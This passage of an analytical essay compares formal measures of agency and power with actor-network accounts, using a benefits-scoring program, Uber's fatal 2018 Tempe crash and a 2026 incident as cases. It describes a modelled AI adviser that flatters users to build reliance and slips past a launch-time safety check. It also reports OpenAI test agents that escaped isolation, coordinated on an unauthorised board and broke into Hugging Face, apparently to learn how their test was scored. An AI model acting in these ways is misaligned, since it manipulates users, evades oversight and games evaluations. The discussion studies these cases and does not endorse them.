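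The program's one bit also depends on an assumption that is much more reasonable for the caseworker. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment is calculated as if the agent were free to take any action on its list, whatever rule it actually follows. The caseworker could press "pay" tomorrow if someone gave her a good reason, but the program will score the man's form 74 every time until its developers change it. The choice that the formula assigns to the program therefore belongs to the developers.

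## What happens to the measures when the agent's boundary moves

The benefits program had one bit of power over the man's payment because the researcher drew a boundary around it and listed its possible scores as actions. She could instead have drawn the boundary around the program and its developers together. Changing the weights would then have been one of the agent's actions, and the calculation would have covered every later claim as well as this one. The software would be the same either way, so it is unclear what a figure for its power describes.

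### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, answer that any such figure depends on choices the person measuring has to make first. They adapt four conditions for agency from a 2009 article by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and adjusts what it does in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

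Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary problem with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person acts and observes with a stick, the stick may count as part of the person or as part of the world. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes, a researcher can put the whole network inside the agent, or only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Nan Jiang that this choice can change which policy is optimal.

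To decide whether something is the source of its own action, a researcher needs a model of what causes what. A wall does something when it falls after a wrecking ball hits it, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. If the researcher left the ball out of her model, she could trace the fall only to the wall.

It is too easy to find goals in a system's behaviour. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Mathematically, a reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour at all. The researcher therefore needs a principle for ruling goals out, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to ask whether it is useful to explain the system by its goals. Whether a system adjusts similarly depends on what counts as adjustment. The benefits program gives different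 scores to different forms, so it adjusts if any change in output counts. But it always gives the same form the same score, so it never adjusts if only changes in its rule count.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't formally define a frame or say how to choose one, and they offer no proof. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. Two boundaries may be possible for the person with the stick, but an explanation of how she found the kerb in the dark should include the stick.

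Their term recalls physics, where an object's speed depends on the observer's frame of reference. Physicists have a rule for converting one observer's measurement into another's, but nobody has supplied such a rule for agency. Two researchers can therefore measure the program's power correctly in different frames and have no way to compare their results.

### Looking for agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) aimed to find agents by experiment instead of assuming where they are. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

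Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to the left, its choice depends on where the cheese usually is, so the method treats the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its aim. Moving the cheese once without the mouse's knowledge would not test this, because the mouse could not respond. They prove that, under certain assumptions, enough experiments of this kind identify which variables in a model are decisions and which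 are the aims they serve.

The test puts some boundaries in unexpected places. A thermostat fails it, because if an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that, for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program is not.

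By this test, the benefits program alone is not an agent either. If the office began to pay claims scoring above 70 and suspend those below, the program would still give the man a score of 74. The program together with developers who would retrain it is an agent, and so is the caseworker, who would click differently as soon as she heard about the new rule.

This is a better guide to who controls the office than a list of actions, because it leads to the developers. But it can find agents only among the variables the researcher put into the model. If she writes the threshold of 70 into the model as a constant, no experiment will identify the manager. She can identify the manager by making the threshold a variable and asking whether it would change if wrongful suspensions became more expensive. Abel and colleagues quote Kenton's team acknowledging that what one discovers is "relative to a frame".

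### Conceding the boundary

Abel and colleagues agree with actor-network writers that nature does not fix an agent's boundary. Latour concluded that an observer should refuse to draw one, whereas Abel and colleagues conclude that she should choose one knowingly, because she cannot measure anything without it. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) also leaves the choice to the observer. It starts with agent and environment as two "observer-specified" systems that disturb each other, and treats the boundary, the scale and the time span as part of the description of the experiment.

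Researchers often model both the agent and its environment as Moore machines, which take in inputs, change state and give outputs. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that nothing in the formulas then distinguishes the two. Callon deliberately adopted a similar symmetry, but the paper treats it as a defect. It proposes moving the boundary inside the system, between a higher level, which has distinct states and a law of its own, and a lower level of continuous quantities that includes both the body and the environment.

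So the formal researchers accept that boundaries are chosen, which is much of what Latour claimed, but they do not accept that the people under study should choose them. Unlike an actor-network description, their measures let a second researcher move the boundary and repeat the calculation. Descriptions have boundaries too, because every observer stops following connections somewhere, but a reader who wanted to move the boundary of Callon's scallop study would have needed to do fieldwork in St Brieuc.

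But declaring a boundary doesn't make it a good one. The supplier of the benefits software could publish a correct figure for the caseworker's power that obscures the supplier's own role by counting it as part of her environment.

### A clerk and a program

An invented example, with arithmetic that comes from no published source, shows how much the figures can change. An office sends a payment only if a clerk and a program both approve it. If the clerk knows that the program will approve, her answer decides whether the payment goes out, and she has 1 bit. If she knows that the program will refuse, she has 0 bits, because her answer cannot change the outcome.

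Suppose instead that, as far as she can tell, the program's answer is a fair coin toss that she never sees. If she says yes with probability q, the payment goes out with probability q/2. An onlooker who knows that she said no is certain of the result, and one who knows that she said yes is one bit uncertain. The information that her answer carries is therefore

I = H(q/2) − q

where H(q/2) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability q/2. The largest value comes at q = 2/5, where the payment goes out one time in five and I = 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322. This equals log₂ 1.25, and it is the same 0.32 bits as that of the caseworker whose supervisor reversed half of her payments. If we draw the boundary around the clerk and the program together, the pair can send the payment or withhold it, and has 1 bit.

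Now suppose the payment goes out only when the two answers differ, as a staircase light with a switch at each end is on only when the switches are in different positions. If the program answers by tossing a fair coin the clerk can't see, payment goes out half the time whether she says yes or no, so she has 0 bits. The program likewise has 0 bits when the clerk answers by coin toss, but together they still have 1 bit.

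| What the clerk knows | Payment needs two yeses | Payment needs different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The program will say yes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The program will say no | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The program's answer is an unseen fair coin toss | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |
| Clerk and program choose together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The separate figures for the clerk and the program can therefore add up to more or less than the power of the pair, which is exactly 1 bit under both rules. Under the rule of two yeses, they add up to less if each one's answer is a coin toss to the other, as happened with the two caseworkers who both had to sign. They add up to 2 bits if each can count on the other's yes. Under the rule of different answers, they can add up to 0. These figures give no basis for saying that the program makes a third of the decision.

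The rule of different answers also separates contribution from control. On any given day, the result would have changed if the clerk had answered the other way, so she always passes Latour's test for an actor. Yet she cannot steer the payment unless she sees the program's answer before giving hers. If she does, she controls the result completely. An office can therefore give her control or take it away by changing the order in which two boxes appear on a screen.

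### Credit for choices that nobody has

The figures for the program are based on the assumption that "yes" and "no" are both open to it. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, warns that a system with only one possible action has an empowerment of zero, however much it moves about. He also warns that a researcher who mistakes an outside influence for an action can measure empowerment that the system doesn't have.

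In Tsiokos's second example, a schedule that the agent cannot affect decides what happens next. If the researcher models the schedule as part of the surroundings, the agent's actions make no difference and it has 0 bits of empowerment. The same system appears to have 1 bit if she models the schedule as the agent's own action. Tsiokos works alone and uses toy models, but both results follow directly from the definition of empowerment, and his simulations add little to them.

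The first warning applies to the man's form, which always scores 74. If 74 counts as a no, the clerk and the program together have 0 bits over his payment under the rule of two yeses, not the 1 bit in the table. If we extend the boundary to include the developers, who can change the program's answer, the figure returns to 1 bit.

A language model that samples its answers at random complicates this, since the same prompt may produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. But varied outputs are not enough for control, because a coin toss also varies and the coin doesn't choose the result.

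### Agents that get in each other's way

Treating the program as a coin toss also fixes its behaviour in advance, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fixed the robot's before they calculated the person's empowerment. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate the empowerment of several agents at once and let each one respond to the others. They treat an agent's actions as a signal that it sends to its own future state. Other agents' actions reach the same state and act as noise, like a second conversation on a crossed telephone line. When an agent has one action and one quantity to control, the formula reduces to

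empowerment = ½ × log₂(1 + own influence ÷ (sensor noise + others' influence))

where influence and noise are variances. An agent with an influence of 3 and a sensor noise of 1 has 1 bit. If a neighbour adds interference of 2, the agent has half a bit.

In larger systems each agent can spread its limited effort over many actions, and the best way to spread it depends on what the others do. Shah and colleagues compute each agent's best response to the rest and repeat this until no agent could gain by changing alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. To make the calculation possible, they treat actions as small changes to what the system would have done by itself.

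Shah and colleagues' first experiment simulates two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent can turn only its own hinge and senses only its own angle. When both agents seek empowerment and one is much stronger, it usually swings upright and stays there, and the tendon holds the weaker one down. When their strengths are similar, both can stand upright together, though each then generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would. The researchers then programmed the right-hand agent to maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. This allowed the left-hand agent to stand upright at strengths that had previously been too low.

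They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. With only this tendency, the flock soon flew in one direction, and average empowerment fell as each agent lost control of its own heading. When every agent sought its own empowerment, the flock formed two streams that flew in opposite directions. In another run, 99 of 100 agents maximised the empowerment of the remaining one, the "leader". The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew against the direction of the others, who lined up with one another.

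The leader is powerful because of what the 99 do, which is how Latour described power in general. Callon would ask how the 99 came to serve it. In this simulation, they serve it because Shah and colleagues gave each agent its objective, and they could have given it another. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, try to bring recruitment into a formal account by treating power partly as an ability to attract the attention of people who can help. The leader's measured power also covers only its control over its own heading, and Shah and colleagues leave measuring influence over others to later work.

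### Power that depends on what others want

Economists have a measure that does cover influence over others. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, study rules, such as voting rules, that turn people's stated preferences into an outcome. They define a person's menu as the outcomes she could bring about by varying the preferences she states while everyone else's stay fixed. Her freedom is her menu of results for herself, and her power over others is her menu of results for them.

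Suppose three caseworkers vote on whether to pay a claim. If the other two disagree, the third has a menu of two outcomes. If they agree, her menu has one outcome, and her vote changes nothing. She can therefore lose her power because a colleague changes his mind, even though her login and the voting rule stay the same. The average size of a voter's menu is one plus the probability that her vote decides the outcome. If her colleagues vote by tossing coins, the average is 1.5. Basteck and Lojkine point out that the established indices of voting power, such as Banzhaf's, are probabilities of this kind under different assumptions about how the others vote.

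The two-item and one-item menus correspond to the clerk's 1 bit and 0 bits when she knows the program's answer. But Basteck and Lojkine can also count a person's effects on others. In one of their examples, three people choose in turn among objects a, b and c, and the second and third both like a best and c least. The first person's choice determines whether the second gets a or b, and can leave the second and third with any of three combinations of objects.

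When people pick in turn, nobody can move another person between more than two objects, but the last to pick never has a choice. Under another rule, called top trading cycles, everyone can choose freely among all the objects for at least some preferences of the others, but one person can sometimes decide which of all the objects another receives. Basteck and Lojkine prove that with four or more people, no rule that is efficient and safe from manipulation by groups can combine the advantages of both.

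They also separate power from getting what one wants, since the slave of a kind master may be content and have no power. The measure applies only to rules under which nobody gains by misstating their preferences. It doesn't cover the benefits office, where a claimant who knew how the program treated job dates could gain by lying about his. Every calculation also takes the rule as given, so a person who can rewrite the voting rule has no larger menu than anyone else unless the researcher adds the rewriting to the model.

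### An adviser that moves across the boundary

An agent's boundary can shift gradually while a system is in use, as it can with Oberman's adviser, which can only send messages. If the user never follows its advice, the adviser is just part of her environment. If she always does, it acts through her. In between, she follows it a fraction ε of the time, and ε can grow as she uses it more.

Oberman sets four conditions on a measure of power for this situation. It should not need a probability distribution over goals. It should track the ability to steer, not the luck of being somewhere rewarding. The adviser's power should be zero if its messages change nothing, and should equal that of a direct actor if the person always obeys. Finally, subtracting one figure from another should give how much the person has lost. He argues that Turner and colleagues' POWER fails the first two conditions. Empowerment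 fails the last, because a loss in bits does not measure how much less the person can get of what she wants.

He therefore uses a second measure alongside the person's guarantee: how far the adviser can push events from the course they would have taken without it. Using both is sensible, since the person cares about what she can secure and her protectors care about what the adviser could do.

His theorems assume that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway. Greater reliance then never increases what she can guarantee, whatever she wants, and never reduces what the adviser can bring about. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 in each round, her loss is at most ε ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and reliance of 5%, she can lose at most 5 out of a maximum possible total of 10. In the worst case, she could therefore lose a great deal from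 a little reliance over a long relationship, though the theorems don't show that she will.

The adviser flatters in a sixteen-round session but not in a fifteen-round one because flattery lowers its approval now and raises it later. In Oberman's example, a flattering message loses the adviser 0.1 of approval immediately, and the first such message adds 0.01 to its approval in every later round. With γ = 0.95, the later gains total about 0.097 in the fifteen-round session, which is less than the loss, and about 0.102 in the sixteen-round one. If the sessions never ended, the adviser would keep flattering until the person followed it roughly 47% of the time, and then stop.

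This undermines one kind of safety check. Suppose an inspector requires, at launch, that no message shift events by more than the current level of reliance. Every message passes, because none can exceed that level, while reliance grows from round to round. Oberman finds two partial safeguards that work better, though neither undoes what the adviser has already steered. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much of her guarantee she can lose, but the adviser still gains by building reliance until it reaches the cap. Regular resets that wipe out the reliance can remove the incentive to build it.

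He also considers a kind adviser that only ever recommends what the person would have done anyway. Her life goes as it would have without the adviser, but her guarantee still falls, because she would keep following its advice for a while if it turned against her. A strength of his approach is that it registers power nobody exercises. But his model is simple. It reduces all of her trust to one number and leaves out changes in what she wants and any skill she loses through disuse.

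### How the links arose and who could undo them

Oberman holds ε fixed when he calculates the person's power. He therefore gets the same figure for two caseworkers who each follow the program's advice 40% of the time, even if one does so to save time and could stop this afternoon while the other has forgotten how to assess a claim.

Moving the agent's boundary would not distinguish a team that suspended claims to clear its queue from one that suspended them because it feared an audit. The figures in these models depend only on the current state and what can happen from there, so any two histories that lead to the same state get the same figures. A researcher who recorded only the clicks would find no difference between the teams. She could add the fear of audits to the state, but only after somebody had asked the teams why they suspended claims.

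Tsiokos comes closest to including upkeep. In his simulated world, damage accumulates and the agent has to use resources to repair it. When he removes repair but actions still use resources, there is no state from which the agent can be sure of keeping itself going. Actor-network writers would recognise the idea that nothing lasts without maintenance. But Tsiokos's agent maintains itself, while the benefits program depends on other people. Suppliers update it, staff type in the forms, and a budget committee renews the money every year, and any of them could stop.

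Two hypothetical offices use the same program to score claims, and their clerks follow it equally often. In one, the manager rents the program and can cancel with a month's notice. In the other, a statute requires it, and the staff who could assess a claim by hand have retired. Until somebody tries to remove the program, empowerment is the same in both offices, whether it is measured for the clerk, for the clerk and the program together, or for the whole front desk.

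A researcher could add the manager as an agent with "cancel" among her actions, and extend the calculation over several months. The manager's figure would then rise in the first office but not in the second. Kenton and colleagues' test would also identify her as an agent if the researcher asked whether the contract would survive a rise in wrongful suspensions. The formal tools can therefore represent the power to undo a link once the researcher knows where to look for it, which requires reading the contract and the statute and finding out who signed them.

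## Automated systems described as networks

Sociologists who study algorithms often read the contracts, sit with the programmers and ask who decided what, and they have learned a good deal about how people build and use automated systems. To test whether describing a system as a network also shows who controls it, we can describe a system that had a fatal failure first as a single agent and then as a network. We can then compare how well each description shows who could have prevented the failure, who could change the system, and who had the information to do either.

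### Studies of calculation and algorithms

In *Economic markets as calculative collective devices*, Callon and Muniesa (2005) took most of their examples from financial markets and mass retail. They argued that a good must be made calculable before anyone can calculate its value, and that people and devices then share the calculation. A shopper comparing two jars of jam, for instance, relies on the labels, the shelf and the supermarket's printed unit price.

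Some actors are much better equipped to calculate than others. Callon and Muniesa held that an actor calculates more powerfully if it can take in a longer list of different things, relate them to one another in more ways, and rank them by more procedures. The man who claims housing benefit knows one claim very well but cannot compare it with any other. The program's supplier can compare thousands of past claims, and can change one answer on a form and see how the score changes. Empowerment does not measure this advantage, because it counts what an agent can bring about. An actor can also have calculating power without control. A university research group with a copy of the program could calculate as well as the supplier and still be unable to get anyone paid.

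In *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021), Florian Jaton describes his fieldwork in a Swiss computer science laboratory that designed image-processing algorithms. One group wanted a program to pick out the parts of a photograph that catch the eye. The researchers collected photographs, paid online workers to mark what stood out in them, and used these marks as the correct answers for both developing and judging the program. Jaton concluded that much of what an algorithm does depends on how people put together the answers it has to match. If the benefits program learned from past claims that caseworkers had labelled as fraud, those caseworkers helped to decide what it would flag as suspicious, and reading its code would not reveal how they had done so.

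In a 2018 article, *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford reached a related conclusion by argument rather than fieldwork. They describe ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. For example, disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, people can look at code without understanding it, and a system may change before anyone inspects it. They recommend looking across a system, at the people and things connected to it, as well as inside it. A claimant who obtained the program's code would not learn from it that the office suspends claims above 70, or that caseworkers have six minutes per file. An auditor would still want the code, because without it she might not think to ask the developers why a job date counts for so much.

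The anthropologist Lucy Suchman shares much of actor-network theory's outlook but objects to its symmetry. In the 1980s, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system could detect only actions that changed the state of the machine, such as opening a cover or pressing a button. It had no access to the users' conversation, in which they puzzled over the instructions and guessed wrongly. If a mistaken action produced the expected signal, the system went on to the next step, whereas a colleague standing beside them would have noticed the trouble.

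In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded edition of 2007, Suchman agreed that people and machines shape each other and that the boundary between them is not natural, but she argued that they do not shape each other in the same way. Brey had objected that a common vocabulary for people and machines leaves out intentions and meanings. Suchman's photocopier study adds a difference that an observer can record on film, which is that the machine could detect little of the user's situation. An observer who uses one vocabulary for both can include this difference if she asks what each participant has access to.

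### Crimes among machines

Some writers on AI now use actor-network theory to discuss AI agents, meaning programs that plan and act with little supervision. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists should study how AI agents interact with one another as well as how people use AI to commit crimes. He bases this argument on the theory's ideas of symmetry, mediation and translation. He concludes that a crime arising among AI agents is a product of the whole network, not only of human programming or intent.

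Actor-network theory helps Campedelli at the outset by letting him treat AI agents as participants in society without claiming that they are conscious. But he takes his definition of agency from philosophers, who look for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. He needs a stricter test than Latour's to single out AI agents, because a speed bump is also an actant, although it has no autonomy.

Campedelli sorts crimes among AI agents into two kinds. In one, people set agents up to break the law, for example by having one agent find susceptible people on social media, another befriend them and a third extract their bank details. In the other, harm emerges from agents that nobody designed to do wrong, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together. The two kinds differ in whether a human intended the crime, and a strictly symmetrical vocabulary has no term for that. He then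 asks whether theories of how people learn crime from their companions also apply to machines. He expects AI behaviour to drift away from human behaviour as developers train models on text that other models have written, and he supports this with a formal argument about training data. None of this depends on actor-network theory, which he hardly uses after his opening chapters.

A stricter follower of the theory would also have questioned Campedelli's starting point. He describes interaction between machines as the first kind of interaction that involves no living thing. But the German petrol-pricing algorithms he cites set prices for businesses that had chosen to use them, and motorists paid those prices. He calls human responsibility in such cases indirect or diffuse, but it looks more diffuse than it needs to because he starts with the machines. He mentions a more thorough use of the theory,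 a 2015 study by van der Wagen and Pieters of botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one user's control. They treated a botnet as a hybrid of people and machines so that they could examine offenders, victims and countermeasures together.

### A death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents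 without assigning fault.

The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the driving system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
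| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her speed.

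Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, although the Tempe police calculated that the car could manage an average of 0.92 g on that road. If preventing a collision required more than the limit, the software waited one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. It then braked as hard as the limit allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

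The car's built-in Volvo emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her walk, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. With Volvo's braking, the car would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

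Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

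Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. The company then replaced the note-taker with a tablet on the dashboard. With one operator in each car, it could run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators (Fortune, 2019). Cameras in Uber's cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Arizona required no application or permit for tests with a person in the car.

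In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, according to BusinessLive's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The judge accepted a plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). According to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the court could reclassify her offence as a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 it announced that it was selling its self-driving division to Aurora.

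### The crash as one agent's act

If we treat the driving system as the agent, its observations are the readings from its radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and its actions are steering, braking and sounding an alert. Vasquez, the engineers and the rest of Uber are then part of the environment.

Whether the driving system could have stopped the car depends on whether we count the one-second wait and the braking limit as part of the agent or part of the car. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB calculated that maximum braking could have stopped the car from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. If the wait and the limit belong to the agent's own rule, the agent had a brake and did not use it. If they are properties of the car, like the grip of its tyres, the agent had no action that could prevent the crash once the software had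 recognised the emergency.

The driving system also could not have chosen differently in the way a person could. Given the same readings, the software would have waited again. We have treated the people who could remove the wait as part of the environment, not as agents. The driving system had information about Herzberg's position for more than five seconds but never classified her as someone walking across the road.

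The prosecution in effect drew a boundary around Vasquez. She could steer, brake or push a red knob on the console to switch off the driving system. She could have stopped the car, and the NTSB found that streetlights lit Herzberg's path and nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat. Her phone was out of the camera's view and no supervisor was watching her, so nobody else could have known at the time that she was not looking at the road. This description clearly and accurately shows who could have prevented the crash in the last few seconds.

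It is much less informative about how Vasquez came to be the only safeguard. She could not alter the software, switch Volvo's braking back on while Uber's system was driving, or bring back the second operator. She would score about as high as an attentive operator on a measure such as empowerment, since both had the same wheel and pedals. Yet the NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself.

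Even the car's level of automation is disputed. On the industry's 0-to-5 scale, a person in a Level 3 car must be ready to take over when prompted, while a Level 4 car needs no such help in the conditions it is built for. The Arizona State Law Journal classifies the test car as Level 3, whereas the NTSB says Uber intended it to be Level 4. Neither level fits Vasquez's job, which was to watch constantly and intervene without a prompt.

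### The crash as a network

An actor-network writer might start with the tasks that Uber had moved between people and devices. The company left part of the work of emergency braking to the human operator when it switched off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it, and it gave note-taking to a tablet when it removed the second operator. The tablet did only part of the second operator's job, much as Latour's door-closer did only some of the porter's, because the second operator had also watched the road and been a reminder to the first. Every serious emergency then had to go through Vasquez, who was a sort of obligatory passage point but had none of the influence that such a position usually brings.

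Suchman's question about access is useful here. The software could register that an operator had touched the wheel or pedals, pushed the knob or undone her seat belt, but it could not detect where she was looking. While the car was moving, the tablet showed Vasquez the route and the car's progress, but not that the software had classified an object ahead as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, then as an object of no specific type. The software gave her no signal when it began its one-second wait, which was partly meant to give her time to take over. The alert sounded only when the wait ended, a fifth of a second before the impact.

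The street also belongs in the account. The city had laid red bricks in an X on the wide median, which looked like a footpath, and had put up four signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk, the nearest of which was 380 feet away. The bricks and the signs therefore prescribed opposite things, although the NTSB could not determine how Herzberg had reached the median. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. Herzberg crossed where state law forbade it, and the NTSB thought that methamphetamine might have affected her judgement. She could have seen the car's headlights and waited, but she could hardly have known that its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

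Government's role in this network lies mainly in what it did not require. A federal agency sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. Software that drives does not fit clearly under either, and the NTSB remarks that in a test car "it might not be immediately apparent who controls the vehicle". The federal agency had invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California alone.

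Many members of this network could have prevented the crash, but at different times. In the last few seconds, only Vasquez and Herzberg could have. In the months before, a supervisor might have watched a recording of Vasquez and seen her using her phone, and a manager could have kept the second operator. The state's governor could have asked for a safety plan before allowing the tests, and perhaps the federal agency could have too.

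The changes people made after the crash are the best evidence of who could change the system. Eight days after the crash, the governor told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's tests. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it had put two people in each car again and limited speeds to 25 mph. It had also removed the one-second wait and allowed the software to brake even if it could only soften a collision. Its engineers had moved their radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands took priority, so that Volvo's braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

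Some of these changes took months of engineering, so Uber making them by December doesn't prove that it could have made them by March. But putting a second person in the car required no new technology, since Uber had done so until about five months before the crash. The changes are also a crude version of the test that Kenton and colleagues use to find agents. The company changed its rule because of a bad outcome, whereas the software alone would have kept applying it.

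Uber already had much of the information that could have prevented the crash. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, although its software could not properly anticipate the situation. Managers also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 who did, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

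A network description can also conceal all this. An observer who only listed what made a difference would give one entry each to the radar frequencies, the tablet, the bricks, the governor and Vasquez. Engineers chose the frequencies and changed them once they had a strong enough reason, but on such a list the frequencies would look like a fact of nature that had forced Uber to switch off Volvo's braking.

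The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing and the state's weak oversight as contributing factors. Asking whether the crash would have happened without each factor does not explain this ranking. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but so would Volvo's braking, according to most of the simulations. The ranking may reflect how close each failure was to the impact, or that watching the road was Vasquez's main duty, but it does not reflect how much of the system each person could have changed.

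### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

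Treating the 700 agents as a single agent identifies a clear attacker, but it leaves out the message board through which they worked together and the people who set up the test. Describing a network instead includes the board and the scoring, but OpenAI then becomes one name among 1,200 agents, a scorer and another company.

Asking the three questions shows this again. Hugging Face could defend its own computers but could not shut down the agents. OpenAI could shut them down, but it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI could also change how it trained, isolated and watched its agents. METR was later able to count the messages, so a record of them existed, just as recordings of Vasquez did.

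In Tempe, one person could have stopped the car and the company could redesign it, so a description had to include both to show who controlled what. In July 2026, OpenAI could both stop and redesign the system, so the network description of this incident shows more about how the attack took shape than about who had control.

### Naming whoever set the rule

The wording of a single sentence can determine whether a reader sees who had control. The NTSB writes in its summary that the system design "precluded activation of emergency braking for collision mitigation", and in its analysis that Uber's division had designed the software to suppress braking for one second. Both statements are accurate, but only the second identifies someone who could have decided otherwise. Either wording could appear in a single-agent description or a network description.

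The descriptions of the Tempe crash showed who had control when they named the people who had set a rule and gave the times when each person could still have acted. It also helped to record what the operator and the software could detect of each other, and which arrangements people changed afterwards. The descriptions hid who had control when they treated a changeable rule as part of the machine or left the people who wrote it outside the agent's boundary. A plain list of contributors also hid it, because it did not distinguish a manager from a radar frequency.

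"Uber" is itself a black box. The NTSB attributes the removal of the second operator to Uber's division and reports the company's explanation that this was an operational decision. An actor-network writer could also ask who in the division proposed the change, whether any operator or supervisor objected, and who had the authority to refuse.

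## Who answers for an outcome when action is shared

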